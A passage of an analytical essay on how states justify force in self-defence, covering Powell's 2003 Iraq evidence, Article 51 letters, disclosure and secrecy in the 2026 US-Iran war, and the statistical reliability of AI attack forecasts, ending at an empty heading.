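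The division chief said that in the last few days before the speech he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and that he mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before. McLaughlin and Tenet denied this. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but found no evidence that anyone passed them on to Powell, who had spent days trying to remove dubious claims from the speech.

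In his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* on 7 March, Blix (2003) told the Council that inspectors had looked for mobile facilities at several sites. They had seen food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned work. These findings could not disprove Powell's claim, because inspectors could not search every truck in Iraq.

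After the invasion, American forces captured two trailers, and in May 2003 the CIA called them probable biological weapons plants. UNMOVIC cautioned in *SC Briefing Notes 6 June 2003* (2003) that the American description did not match anything Iraq had shown the inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen. Curveball's former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, when the secret programme supposedly began, and travel records showed that he had been abroad at the time of the fatal accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

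### Satellite images of munitions sites

Powell warned the Council that satellite photographs were hard for most people, including him, to interpret. He then showed an image of bunkers at Taji, where he said a guard post and a decontamination vehicle were "sure signs" of chemical weapons. Both were gone in a later image, taken the day UN inspectors arrived. He suspected somebody had tipped Iraq off.

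Blix answered this on 14 February. He said that Taji was a declared site that Iraq would have expected the inspectors to visit, that the two images were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity". He also reported that in more than 400 unannounced inspections, his teams had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming.

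The photographs mattered beyond Taji because the agencies had used similar images to conclude that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. Their main clue was the "Samarra-type" tanker truck, which Iraq had used with chemical weapons in the 1980s. According to the commission, the agencies inferred from the trucks that chemical weapons were present, from the number of trucks that Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its forces, and from this that production had restarted within the past year. If each of these three inferences had been 80 percent likely given the one before it, the conclusion would have been only about 51 percent likely, but the estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons. The trucks could also have been carrying water or standing by to put out fires.

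The apparent increase in truck traffic may have been partly an illusion. American satellites began photographing suspected weapons sites much more often in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice more activity. Many analysts did not know that the satellites were taking more pictures. An AI model that counts trucks in images would make the same mistake unless its designers corrected for the number of images.

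Powell also showed the site at al-Musayyib, where Iraqis had bulldozed the ground and removed the topsoil. He said a human source had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons there. After the war, American imagery analysts reexamined al-Musayyib, using interviews with its former commanders, and concluded that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and supply work.

The estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile had even weaker support. Powell called 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent a "conservative estimate". The National Intelligence Estimate gave the same range but stated that there was "little specific information" behind it. The 100-ton figure was based largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks, and the 500-ton figure partly on the size of its stockpile before 1991. In November 2002 the intelligence agencies wrote that they had "almost no information on the size, composition,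 or location" of the stockpile. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991.

### Intercepted calls

Powell played three recordings of Iraqi officers. In the first, recorded the day before inspections resumed, a colonel worried about a "modified vehicle" and said, "We evacuated everything." In the second, from 30 January, headquarters told an officer to check for "forbidden ammo", clean out scrap areas and destroy the message. In the third, one commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions.

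These recordings were the closest thing to direct evidence in the speech, and the Council could hear them. But Powell supplied much of the interpretation. After the third recording, he gave his version of what the officer meant: "Stop talking about it. They are listening to us." The White House transcript puts these words in quotation marks, although they are not in the lines of the call he had just read out.

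The second call also has an innocent reading. Inspectors had found 12 empty chemical warheads on 16 January, and four days later Iraq had promised to search for more. Keeping that promise required an order to look for forbidden ammunition. The instruction to destroy the message is harder to explain this way and would reasonably have made anyone suspicious.

Blix did not comment on the calls. The commission said little about them in its public report, but it found that most of the intercepts the agencies had cited on chemical weapons contained nothing usable. Interviews after the war suggested that Iraqi generals and senior defence officials believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, although they knew nothing about it themselves. An accurate intercept can therefore still mislead, because the officer speaking may be wrong about his own government.

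### Links to al-Qaeda

The alleged link to terrorists made Iraq's disarmament a matter of United States security. Powell said that Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a militant associated with al-Qaeda, had spent two months in Baghdad for medical treatment, and that his network ran a poisons camp in north-eastern Iraq. He acknowledged that the camp was in a Kurdish area outside Saddam Hussein's control, but said that Baghdad had an agent among the leaders of the group that controlled the area.

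Powell's most serious allegation came from a captured al-Qaeda member, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom he did not name. Al-Libi had said that Iraq offered two al-Qaeda associates training in chemical or biological weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency had judged a year earlier that he was probably misleading his interrogators. Al-Libi withdrew the story in 2004 and said he had invented it to escape harsh treatment in Egyptian custody.

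Blix and ElBaradei could not check the alleged link between Iraq and al-Qaeda for the Council, since their job was to look for weapons. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that it had found contacts between the two but no working relationship. In 2006 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that Saddam Hussein had distrusted al-Qaeda and had tried to capture Zarqawi. This part of the speech was the hardest for outsiders to test, and the later investigations left its central claim with almost no support.

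### The missiles

One claim Powell got right was that Iraq's al-Samoud 2 missile could fly further than 150 kilometres. A panel of international experts, using data that Iraq had supplied, agreed unanimously. Blix told the Council that Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles under UN supervision by 7 March, and that this was a substantial measure of disarmament.

The agencies also believed that Iraq had hidden up to a few dozen older Scud-type missiles. They inferred this mostly from discrepancies in Iraq's records, and the Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had kept none. By contrast, everyone agreed that the al-Samoud existed, and experts could calculate its range.

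### Why officials sounded so certain

According to the Arms Control Association, the Silberman-Robb Commission told Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors, and in 1991 the agencies had been embarrassed to learn how far his nuclear programme had advanced. Other countries' services also thought he had banned weapons. But the commission found that a reasonable suspicion "hardened into a presumption", and that analysts then wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons. In one memorandum, the CIA interpreted years of fruitless searches for mobile laboratories as a sign that they were "well hidden".

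Resolution 1441 may have made it easier to treat missing records as evidence of weapons, because it required Iraq to prove that it had no banned weapons. But a legal duty to produce records has no bearing on how likely it is that weapons exist.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the main judgments in the October 2002 estimate. It blamed groupthink and the habit of building one assessment on top of another. It also found that the CIA's published version of the secret estimate omitted the names of agencies that disagreed and many phrases, such as "we judge", that had marked conclusions as opinions.

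Officials also heard the same evidence many times. The president's daily briefing consisted of short articles with bold headlines, and the commission found that a steady run of them seemed to confirm a claim even when they all came from one source. The ICJ had warned in 1986 that newspaper reports can mislead in the same way. The hundred reports from Curveball, for example, did not corroborate one another. As the National Security Archive notes, both the Senate committee and the commission traced Powell's claim about biological weapons mainly to him. Some analysts also became more confident about chemical weapons once they believed in the mobile laboratories.

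Doubts about Curveball became weaker as they moved up the hierarchy. The CIA officer who argued against him in December was blunt, but a memorandum on the meeting by an aide to McLaughlin began with the reasons for believing him and left the doubts until later. The estimate had described him as "credible", by which the analysts apparently meant that the machines he described could work, though most readers would have taken it to mean that he was honest.

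Neither the commission nor the 2004 Senate report found that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. Politics may still have had an effect, since the commission reported that CIA managers were slow to give up on Curveball partly because of how doing so would look to their superiors.

Britain's failures were similar. Lord Butler found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was, and so relied on it more heavily than was justified. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry found in 2016 that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, and that Britain's senior intelligence committee should have told Blair so. Blair had claimed near-certainty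 on evidence that might not have met even a much lower standard of proof.

### The time the inspectors did not get

Inspections had resumed on 27 November 2002, after a gap of four years. On 7 March 2003 Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". Iraq had been slow to cooperate on substance, and Blix thought that outside pressure had produced much of the recent improvement, so the troops massing in the region were probably helping the inspectors. He wanted better information about where to look more than extra staff.

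Some Council members wanted more time, while others said that Iraq was giving way only because it feared an attack, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March. The next day Blix presented the Council with his plan for the remaining work, and the war began.

The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the governments had not exhausted the peaceful options and that the invasion was not a last resort. Under a claim of self-defence, the invasion would therefore have failed the requirement of necessity. By 7 March the inspectors had undermined two of the nuclear claims, and their findings should have made the American and British governments less sure of the others. More time for inspections would have helped only if officials had been willing to change their minds and had not taken every empty site as proof of concealment.

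### What the open presentation achieved

Because Powell made specific claims in public, other people could test them. Blix could explain why he doubted the images of Taji because the Council had seen them too. The IAEA could tell that the Niger documents were forged just by reading them, while the CIA had let six months pass after the papers reached the embassy in Rome. Powell also seems to have been more careful because he would be speaking in public, since he and his staff spent days cutting weak material from the speech.

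Iraq could reply, but not on equal terms. Its ambassador, Aldouri (2003), complained in a letter that Powell had spoken for 90 minutes while he was given seven. He sent the Council detailed written comments two weeks later. Many of Iraq's denials turned out to be true, but its past lies gave the other governments good reason to doubt them.

Powell's speech did not win over the Council. The United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003) records that several members asked that day for more time for inspections and that France proposed strengthening them. The United States and Britain later gave up trying to pass a resolution that would have clearly supported war. Making the evidence public did not prevent the invasion, but it let governments give reasons for refusing to endorse it and left a detailed record that later inquiries could use to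 assess the claims.

Openness was least useful where Powell had to protect a source. He showed the Council drawings of Curveball's trucks, but he did not say who Curveball was, that no American had been able to question him, or where the trucks were supposed to be. Other governments therefore could not check the story against the site and discover that a wall blocked the trucks' path.

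## What a state must disclose, and to whom

The UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report this to the Security Council, but no rule requires it to show the Council its evidence. The United States also did not have to show the Council its evidence against Iraq in 2003. Beyond the report, a government mostly decides for itself what to reveal, and whether to reveal it to allies, its own legislature or the public.

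### The letter to the Security Council

Article 51 requires states to report "measures taken" in self-defence to the Security Council "immediately", but it does not mention their grounds for acting. Mexico convened a UN meeting on Article 51 in 2021, and the United Nations (2021) summary notes that the article "is not prescriptive" about what states' letters to the Council should contain.

Most letters are short, and a typical one names the operation, invokes Article 51, describes an attack or a threat, and asserts that the response was necessary and proportionate. Researchers at Harvard Law School catalogued more than 400 apparent self-defence communications from 1945 to 2018. In one from 2014, the United States reported that it had captured Ahmed Abu Khattalah in Libya over the 2012 attacks on its mission in Benghazi. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website about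 the Council's practice, the letter cited a "painstaking investigation" which had determined that he was planning more attacks. That phrase gave other governments no evidence they could check.

*O dever de comunicar ao conselho de segurança*, a study of recent letters, proposes that each letter should at a minimum refer specifically to Article 51, give information on the conditions for self-defence, and include whatever else the Council would need to act. It identifies the Council's own inaction as the main obstacle. At the 2021 meeting, participants complained that the letters were hard to find, and most participating states thought that silence about a letter should not count as accepting it.

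The duty to report has had some effect in court. The United States never reported its operations against Nicaragua to the Council as self-defence. In 1986 the ICJ held that under customary law a missing report does not defeat a claim, but that it may help show whether the state "was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence". The Court pointed out that the United States had used the same argument against the Soviet Union over Afghanistan. In Armed Activities it observed that Uganda had reported nothing in August and early September 1998, when its offensive began. A government can avoid this problem by sending a letter with almost nothing in it, so the duty does little to make states disclose evidence.

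"Immediately" has no agreed definition. In October 2001 the United States sent its letter on the day it began bombing Afghanistan. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) came five days after the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the letter on the 2026 war came ten days after the war began.

### The argument for publishing evidence

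After the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, Sudan asked the Security Council to send a team to inspect the ruins. The American case depended heavily on a soil sample the CIA had obtained near the plant, so an inspection might have helped settle the matter. The United States opposed the request, and the Council never sent anyone.

Jules Lobel, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, criticised the strikes the following year. He argued that a state using force against terrorists should have to submit its evidence to international scrutiny, because a government that judges its own facts will often get them wrong. Mary Ellen O'Connell's demand for clear and convincing evidence also supports disclosure, because other governments cannot tell whether a state met any standard if it keeps its evidence to itself. Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes, as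 the IAEA did with the forged Niger documents.

### The argument for secrecy

Evidence of a coming attack often comes from an informant or an intercepted message, and publishing it may get the informant killed or prevent further interceptions. In April 1986 President Reagan justified the bombing of Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin about the bombing of a nightclub. The disclosure made his case much more persuasive, but it revealed to Libya that the United States was reading its messages, and Libya reportedly changed its codes.

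The need for speed is a weaker argument against disclosure than the need to protect a source, which can last for decades. A state under attack cannot stop to prepare a dossier, but the emergency usually ends within days or weeks, so it only justifies publishing later.

The British and American governments have both denied that the law requires a state to disclose its evidence, most explicitly for cyber operations, where the victim often has to identify the attacker from secret intelligence. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said in November 2016 that a state need not reveal its evidence of who was responsible before taking appropriate action, though it might face political pressure to do so. Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, took the same view in 2018. A group of government experts at the UN had agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations, but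 its report was not binding.

Current law probably supports Egan and Wright, since neither the Charter nor any ICJ judgment contains a general duty to publish evidence. But other governments do not have to believe a state's claim if it keeps its evidence secret.

### Photographs in 1962 and a private briefing in 2001

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson showed the Security Council enlarged aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, had just refused to say whether the missiles were there. The photographs were persuasive because they showed physical objects that other countries' experts could identify. They also revealed less about American surveillance than an intercept would have, since the Soviet Union already knew about the spy planes and had shot one down in 1960. The United States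 based its naval blockade mainly on a decision by the Organization of American States, not on Article 51.

Stevenson had also shown the UN a photograph in April 1961 of a bomber that he said Cuban defectors had flown. The CIA had painted the plane in Cuban colours to hide its own part in an attack on Cuba's airfields, and had not told him. Because the picture was public, journalists were able to notice that the plane's nose did not match those of Cuba's bombers.

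In 2001 the United States disclosed much less. In its letter of 7 October, it said it had "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaeda had played a central role in the September 11 attacks, but attached none of it. Powell had promised a public paper setting out the evidence, but the administration dropped the idea. Instead, an American official gave NATO allies a classified briefing on 2 October. Two days later Britain published a summary of the case against Osama bin Laden, with a warning that it was not meant to support a prosecution.

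Few governments objected. Al-Qaeda had attacked American targets before, and the Security Council had already recognised the right of self-defence in its resolutions on the attacks. The episode therefore offers little guidance on what a state should disclose when other governments doubt that an attack happened or was coming.

### Secret documents before the Court

The ICJ can ask a state for documents and formally note a refusal, but it cannot force the state to produce them.

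In Corfu Channel, Albania argued that British warships had entered the strait to intimidate it, not simply to pass through. The Court asked Britain for the naval orders for the voyage, known as XCU. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court said it could draw no conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships' actions showed, and it held that the passage was innocent. Anthony Carty, an international lawyer who later studied the orders in the British archives, argued that they would have damaged Britain's case.

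In the Bosnia genocide case, Bosnia asked the ICJ to obtain the full minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, which directed the army. Serbia had given the minutes to the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on condition that parts stayed confidential, so the public versions were redacted. The Court declined the request because Bosnia already had extensive other evidence. On the redactions, it wrote only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions from them. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that it should have demanded the full minutes or at least been more willing to infer what the redacted parts contained.

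The European Court of Human Rights has been less tolerant of states that withhold evidence. In 2014 it drew inferences against Poland for not handing over documents about a secret CIA prison on its territory.

Britain and Serbia were each resisting an accusation when they withheld their papers. A state that claims self-defence, by contrast, has the burden of proof, so withholding evidence weakens its own case. This is roughly what happened to the American claim about arms shipments from Nicaragua, which rested partly on intelligence that the judges never saw.

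### The American letter on the 2026 war

Michael Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, spoke in the Security Council on the day the war on Iran began. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) is two pages long and has no annex. In it, the United States claims individual self-defence and collective self-defence of Israel, and calls the war the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". It lists hostile acts starting with the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. It also says that the United States had tried and exhausted peaceful measures, and that Iran had "massively expanded" its missile production since June 2025, but gives no figures for that expansion.

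The letter's only reference to imminence is a statement that any analysis of it must account for "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". It does not identify an attack that Iran was about to make. Israel also sent a letter that day. *A diplomatic front to legitimize the attack on Iran* (Meletis, 2026) reports that the two governments argued that Iran's policies threatened Israel's existence.

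Brian Finucane, who had helped draft such letters for the US government, criticised this one in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* for not specifying which Iranian armed attack on Israel gave rise to a right of collective self-defence. The letter cites attacks by Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and militias in Iraq and Syria, but does not explain why the law would treat those attacks as Iran's own. Finucane also rejected the claim that the United States had exhausted diplomacy, since the Omani mediators had said shortly before the war that technical talks would continue the following week.

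The letter is strongest on the more than 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, because earlier letters had reported them at the time. But even if Iran was responsible for all of them, the United States would have to show why it needed to use force in February 2026.

Other governments did not press hard for more disclosure. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors, wrote in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* that international lawyers broadly agreed that the war was unlawful, while many Western governments reacted mildly. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was not the time to lecture allies. Governments that back a war before seeing any evidence give the attacker little reason to produce it.

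### What officials told Congress

On the first day of the war, senior officials told reporters that Trump had acted partly because there were signs that Iran might strike American forces, "perhaps preemptively". The next day, Pentagon officials briefed congressional staff behind closed doors. Two people familiar with the briefing told Reuters that the officials had acknowledged there was no intelligence that Iran planned to attack American forces first. The officials still maintained that Iran's missiles and its allied militias posed an imminent threat to American interests.

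This account comes from two anonymous sources, but other evidence supports it. On 2 March the White House (2026) sent Congress the report that the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, requires when American forces enter hostilities. It described the threat as having become "untenable" and, as Shany and Cohen noticed, did not mention an imminent attack. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20260302A* (2026), an entry in a database of these reports, records no classified annex. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had meanwhile suggested a different reason, that Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then have retaliated against American forces, an explanation he later retreated from. On 17 March Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned and wrote in a public letter that Iran had "posed no imminent threat".

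Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified to the Senate the next day. In her written statement, she said that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its uranium enrichment since the American strikes of June 2025. She left this out when she spoke, and told senators that Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact* (2026) reports that she blamed a lack of time, and acknowledged under questioning that the written version reflected the intelligence agencies' assessment. The written sentence about enrichment, which the administration published almost by accident, is probably the most useful official evidence about the nuclear threat to have become public.

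When senators asked whether the threat had been imminent, Gabbard said the president was the "only person" who could determine that. She repeated this in the House a day later, according to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026). The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, did call Iran an "immediate threat", citing its missile build-up during the negotiations.

Gabbard's answer makes some sense as a description of who decides in Washington, but not as an account of international law, because the ICJ treats necessity as an objective question that no president can settle for other states. She also left out the factual part of the question, which was hers to answer. Imminence is partly a legal judgment, but intelligence officers are responsible for assessing facts such as whether Iran had issued orders to attack.

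Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official at the time, defended the decision to invade Iraq by arguing that imminence is the wrong standard. He considered it too vague and debatable for presidents to need intelligence experts to agree that a threat is imminent. If he is right, officials should explain what standard they used instead, because Congress cannot assess the evidence without knowing what it was supposed to prove.

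### The defences of legality

Almost two months into the war, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a much fuller argument. The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026) noted that the department posted it on its website but did not send it to the media, as it usually does. In the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that Iran had been attacking the United States and Israel for years, that the resulting armed conflict continued after the June 2025 ceasefire, and that a state in an ongoing conflict need not justify each new operation. He added that the operation would meet the tests of necessity and proportionality anyway.

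In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, Finucane welcomed the memorandum's publication but disagreed with its argument. Rubinstein had written that nobody declared an end to hostilities in 2025. Finucane replied that Trump had announced the war's "Official END" that June, and that in October the State Department had listed it among eight wars the president had ended. Rubinstein relied on a speech by Egan, but Egan had spoken only about imminence in conflicts with armed groups and did not say that states could stop applying necessity and proportionality. Finucane also noted that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country between June 2025 and the new war.

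Charles Dunlap, a retired senior US Air Force lawyer, defends the war in Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*. He accepts the theory of an ongoing conflict, but also argues that Iran posed an imminent threat if lawyers judge imminence by context as well as time. He cites Iran's stockpile of about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which inspectors could no longer locate with certainty, and Rubio's warning that within 12 to 18 months Iran would have too many missiles and drones for anyone to stop it. This repeats the "last window of opportunity" argument, and none of these figures shows that Iran had decided to attack.

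Some defenders also argue that the public lacks the full picture. *You Bet This Is A War of Choice. Just Not America's*, a Washington Post article by the law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie that JINSA reprinted, says the administration might find it difficult to answer critics about the nuclear threat without releasing classified information. This is a fair point in principle, because reporters and law professors have not seen the intelligence, and the most sensitive reports may go only to a few congressional leaders.

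But several people who did have access disputed that secret proof of an imminent attack existed, including Kent and, if Reuters's sources are right, the Pentagon's briefers. If the administration had such proof, it is odd that its chief international lawyer dropped the argument that proof would have supported. His new argument relies on past attacks and ceasefire announcements, which are mostly public, so the need to protect sources cannot explain the gaps that Finucane found.

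### What has come out since

Most of what has emerged since April came from leaks. In August, Arab News' *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (2026) reported that Israel had passed on several warnings of Iranian plots to kill the president and that American intelligence could not confirm them, citing one current and two former officials. This matters to the legal case because Rubinstein's memorandum cites Iranian plots against American officials. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* describes prewar warnings to Trump about regional attacks and heavy casualties, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. These warnings concern the consequences of attacking Iran, so they matter more for proportionality than for imminence.

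On 31 August, with the two sides exchanging fire again, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman proposed in Just Security that Congress create a bipartisan commission that could compel testimony. They noted that the administration had never answered many of the questions they had asked in the first two days of the Iran war. Pompilio's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had released a redacted legal opinion on the Venezuela operation within weeks. But in November, Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memos threaten to turn Trump's court pick into a 'self-own'* (2026) still described the legal memos behind the administration's most controversial military operations as secret. Later that month, Finucane and Bridgeman's *What Can Congress Do to Stop the Iran War?* (2026) discussed how Congress could end the war, though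 Congress had still not fully examined the evidence for it.

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026) proposes that whenever a president uses force, Congress receive a record of what the intelligence agencies had assessed beforehand. The record would include the agencies' confidence in each judgment, gaps in the intelligence they had collected, any dissents, and the assumptions behind the administration's theory of success. The article argues that the agencies' warnings on Iran were sound and that Trump disregarded them. A record made in advance would let Congress test that claim without relying on leaks.

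### If a model's output were part of the case

If the letter of 10 March had added that an AI system estimated an 80 percent chance of an Iranian attack on American forces within 30 days, it would have satisfied Article 51 just as well. But other governments would have had a precise number they could not check. To make the number checkable, the United States would have had to disclose much more, and it could have shared some of that only with a small audience.

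| What to disclose | What it would let people check | Who could probably see it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and the date of the answer | Whether "attack" meant one militia rocket or a missile barrage, and whether the forecast came before the decision | The public |
| Every answer the model gave | Whether officials quoted the highest of several estimates | Legislative committees, a court |
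| The data and its provenance | Whether an ally supplied the key reports, or many reports came from one source | Legislative committees, perhaps close allies |
| The same version of the model, with its settings | Whether a second run gives a similar answer | An independent expert |
| Analysts' own assessments and dissents | Whether people who knew Iran well disagreed with the model | Legislative committees |

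Officials could easily neglect the second row. If they ran the system ten times and got estimates between 35 and 80 percent, a letter quoting only the 80 would be accurate but badly misleading. Disclosing the information in the third row would have exposed one problem in the Iran case, because a model that treated Israel's warnings as established facts could have produced a high estimate from reports that American officials could not verify.

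A state would have its usual reasons to keep an AI threat assessment secret, along with some new ones. An adversary that learned which signs raise the model's estimate could hide them, or fake them to make a rival look dangerous. The company that built the system might also object to revealing how it works. However, an outside expert can rerun a stored model on stored data as often as necessary, whereas American intelligence officers could not question the informant Curveball themselves until a year after the invasion of Iraq. A government could let one trusted expert rerun the model and publish only the findings.

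A court would be harder to satisfy, because the ICJ normally lets each side see and answer the other's evidence and has no settled procedure for examining a document that one side may not read. The United States would have had to show Iran its model's records or argue its case without them.

A government that cannot publish its records immediately could still prove later that it had not altered them. It could compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and include it in its Article 51 letter without revealing the file's contents. Years later, a court or commission could check that the file it received was the one that existed when the war began. The government would also need to keep a working copy of the model, and if a contractor owned the system, the contract would have to allow this.

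## How reliable a model's estimate of an attack can be

If the American letter of March 2026 had contained an 80 percent estimate, that number would have been only as reliable as the method used to convert warning signs into a probability. This conversion is easy to get wrong because wars between states are rare, and even a good detector of a rare event gives mostly false alarms.

### From an alarm to a probability

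Suppose state A runs a model that checks the intelligence on state B every week and raises an alarm when the signs point to an attack. In this invented example, B attacks in 0.2 percent of weeks (the base rate), or about once in ten years. The model raises an alarm before 90 percent of attacks and in 5 percent of quiet weeks. An attack is then about 3.5 percent likely after an alarm, but an official who didn't know the base rate might think it was about 90 percent likely.

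Over 10,000 weeks, the model would do this:

| | Weeks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks | 20 | 18 |
| B does not attack | 9,980 | 499 |
| Total | 10,000 | 517 |

Only 18 of the 517 alarms come before an attack, so an alarm means about a 3.5 percent chance of one. With b for the base rate, h for the share of attacks the model catches and f for the false-alarm rate, the calculation is:

chance of attack after an alarm = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

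The alarm is still useful. It raises the chance of an attack about 17-fold, which is a good reason to put air defences on alert and ask for better intelligence.

Catching more attacks would barely change the result. If the model caught all 20, the chance that an alarm was correct would still be only 3.9 percent. For that chance to reach 75 percent with 18 attacks caught, the model could give only six false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 0.06 percent.

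A would also have to show that its model was that good. If the model's true false-alarm rate were 0.06 percent per quiet week, the chance of no false alarms in about 5,000 quiet weeks would be 5 percent. So A could claim a lower rate with 95 percent confidence only after about 5,000 quiet weeks, or 96 years, without an alarm. One false alarm during that time would raise the requirement to about 7,900 quiet weeks.

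A could test the model faster by running it on a hundred pairs of neighbouring states for a year, but most borders are calm, so A would learn little about how often the model raises false alarms in a crisis. The tense weeks of a single crisis also resemble each other, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent tests.

This arithmetic assumes a random week, but leaders consult a model when they already have reason to fear an attack. If B is massing troops and A's analysts put the chance of an attack at 10 percent, an alarm from the same model raises it to 67 percent. But if the analysts' estimate and the model's alarm are both based on the troops, A has counted the same evidence twice. The false-alarm rate is probably also higher in a crisis. If it were 20 percent, the same alarm would raise the chance of an attack to only 33 percent.

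Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) describes a test of conflict forecasts on 310 cases from five countries at war. Violence escalated in 21 percent of the cases, and at that rate an alarm from A's model would be right 83 percent of the time.

Doctors and health officials routinely make such calculations. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) doubted that leaders make calculations as detailed when deciding on war, and hoped that machine learning might prompt them to.

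### Several warnings from one source

A second alarm greatly strengthens the evidence of an attack if it is independent of the first. An alarm from a model like A's multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, because the model is 18 times as likely to raise an alarm before an attack as in a quiet week. Two independent alarms multiply the odds by 324, and three by 5,832.

| Alarms in the same week | Chance of an attack |
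|---|---|
| One | 3.5 percent |
| Two, independent | 39 percent |
| Three, independent | 92 percent |
| Three, with a shared error in one quiet week in 1,000 | 57 percent |
| Three, with a shared error in one quiet week in 100 | 13 percent |
| Three that copy one source | 3.5 percent |

In the rows with a shared error, a single mistake, such as a false report that all three systems read, sometimes sets them all off at once. Each system still raises false alarms in 5 percent of quiet weeks, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. One shared mistake about every two years is enough to lower the probability of an attack when all three raise an alarm from 92 percent to 13 percent.

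The bottom row shows the mistake that American analysts made with Curveball's hundred reports. AI makes this mistake easier to repeat, because one system may summarise a report, another may score the summary, and a third may read both. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text.

ForecastBench, a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems questions from prediction markets together with the current market price. Dominus (2026), a forum writer who recomputed the results, found that 442 of the 527 entrants were less accurate than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. An official who consulted a prediction market and then a model that had seen its price would have something closer to one estimate than two independent ones.

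### Calibration and rare events

A model is well calibrated if the events it rates at 80 percent happen about 80 percent of the time. To check this, a tester collects all the forecasts near 80 percent, counts how many came true, and does the same at other levels. Testers also use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

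Both measures can give a useless model a good score when the event is rare. A program that printed "0.2 percent" every week would be perfectly calibrated for B's attacks and would have a Brier score of about 0.002, but it would never warn anyone. A needs to know whether the model's high estimates are right, and it will have very few of those to check. Suppose a model has made ten forecasts of 80 percent and eight came true. If its forecasts at that level came true only 60 percent of the time in the long run, it would still get eight or more out of ten right about one time in six. A tester would need several dozen such forecasts to distinguish a true rate of 80 percent from one of 60 percent with any confidence.

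The events must also be similar enough to count together. Argentina's landing on the Falklands in 1982 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 were both surprise seizures of territory, but a model trained on one would have learned little about the other's leaders, forces or motives. Deeks and colleagues were unsure whether enough accurate historical data existed to build predictive models of attacks, partly because many older records were not in electronic form.

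Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If A bombs B's launchers after an 80 percent warning, nobody will find out whether B would have fired. If A confronts B privately and B stands down, the forecast will look wrong even if it was right. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because acting on their forecasts does not change the weather.

### Changed circumstances and deception

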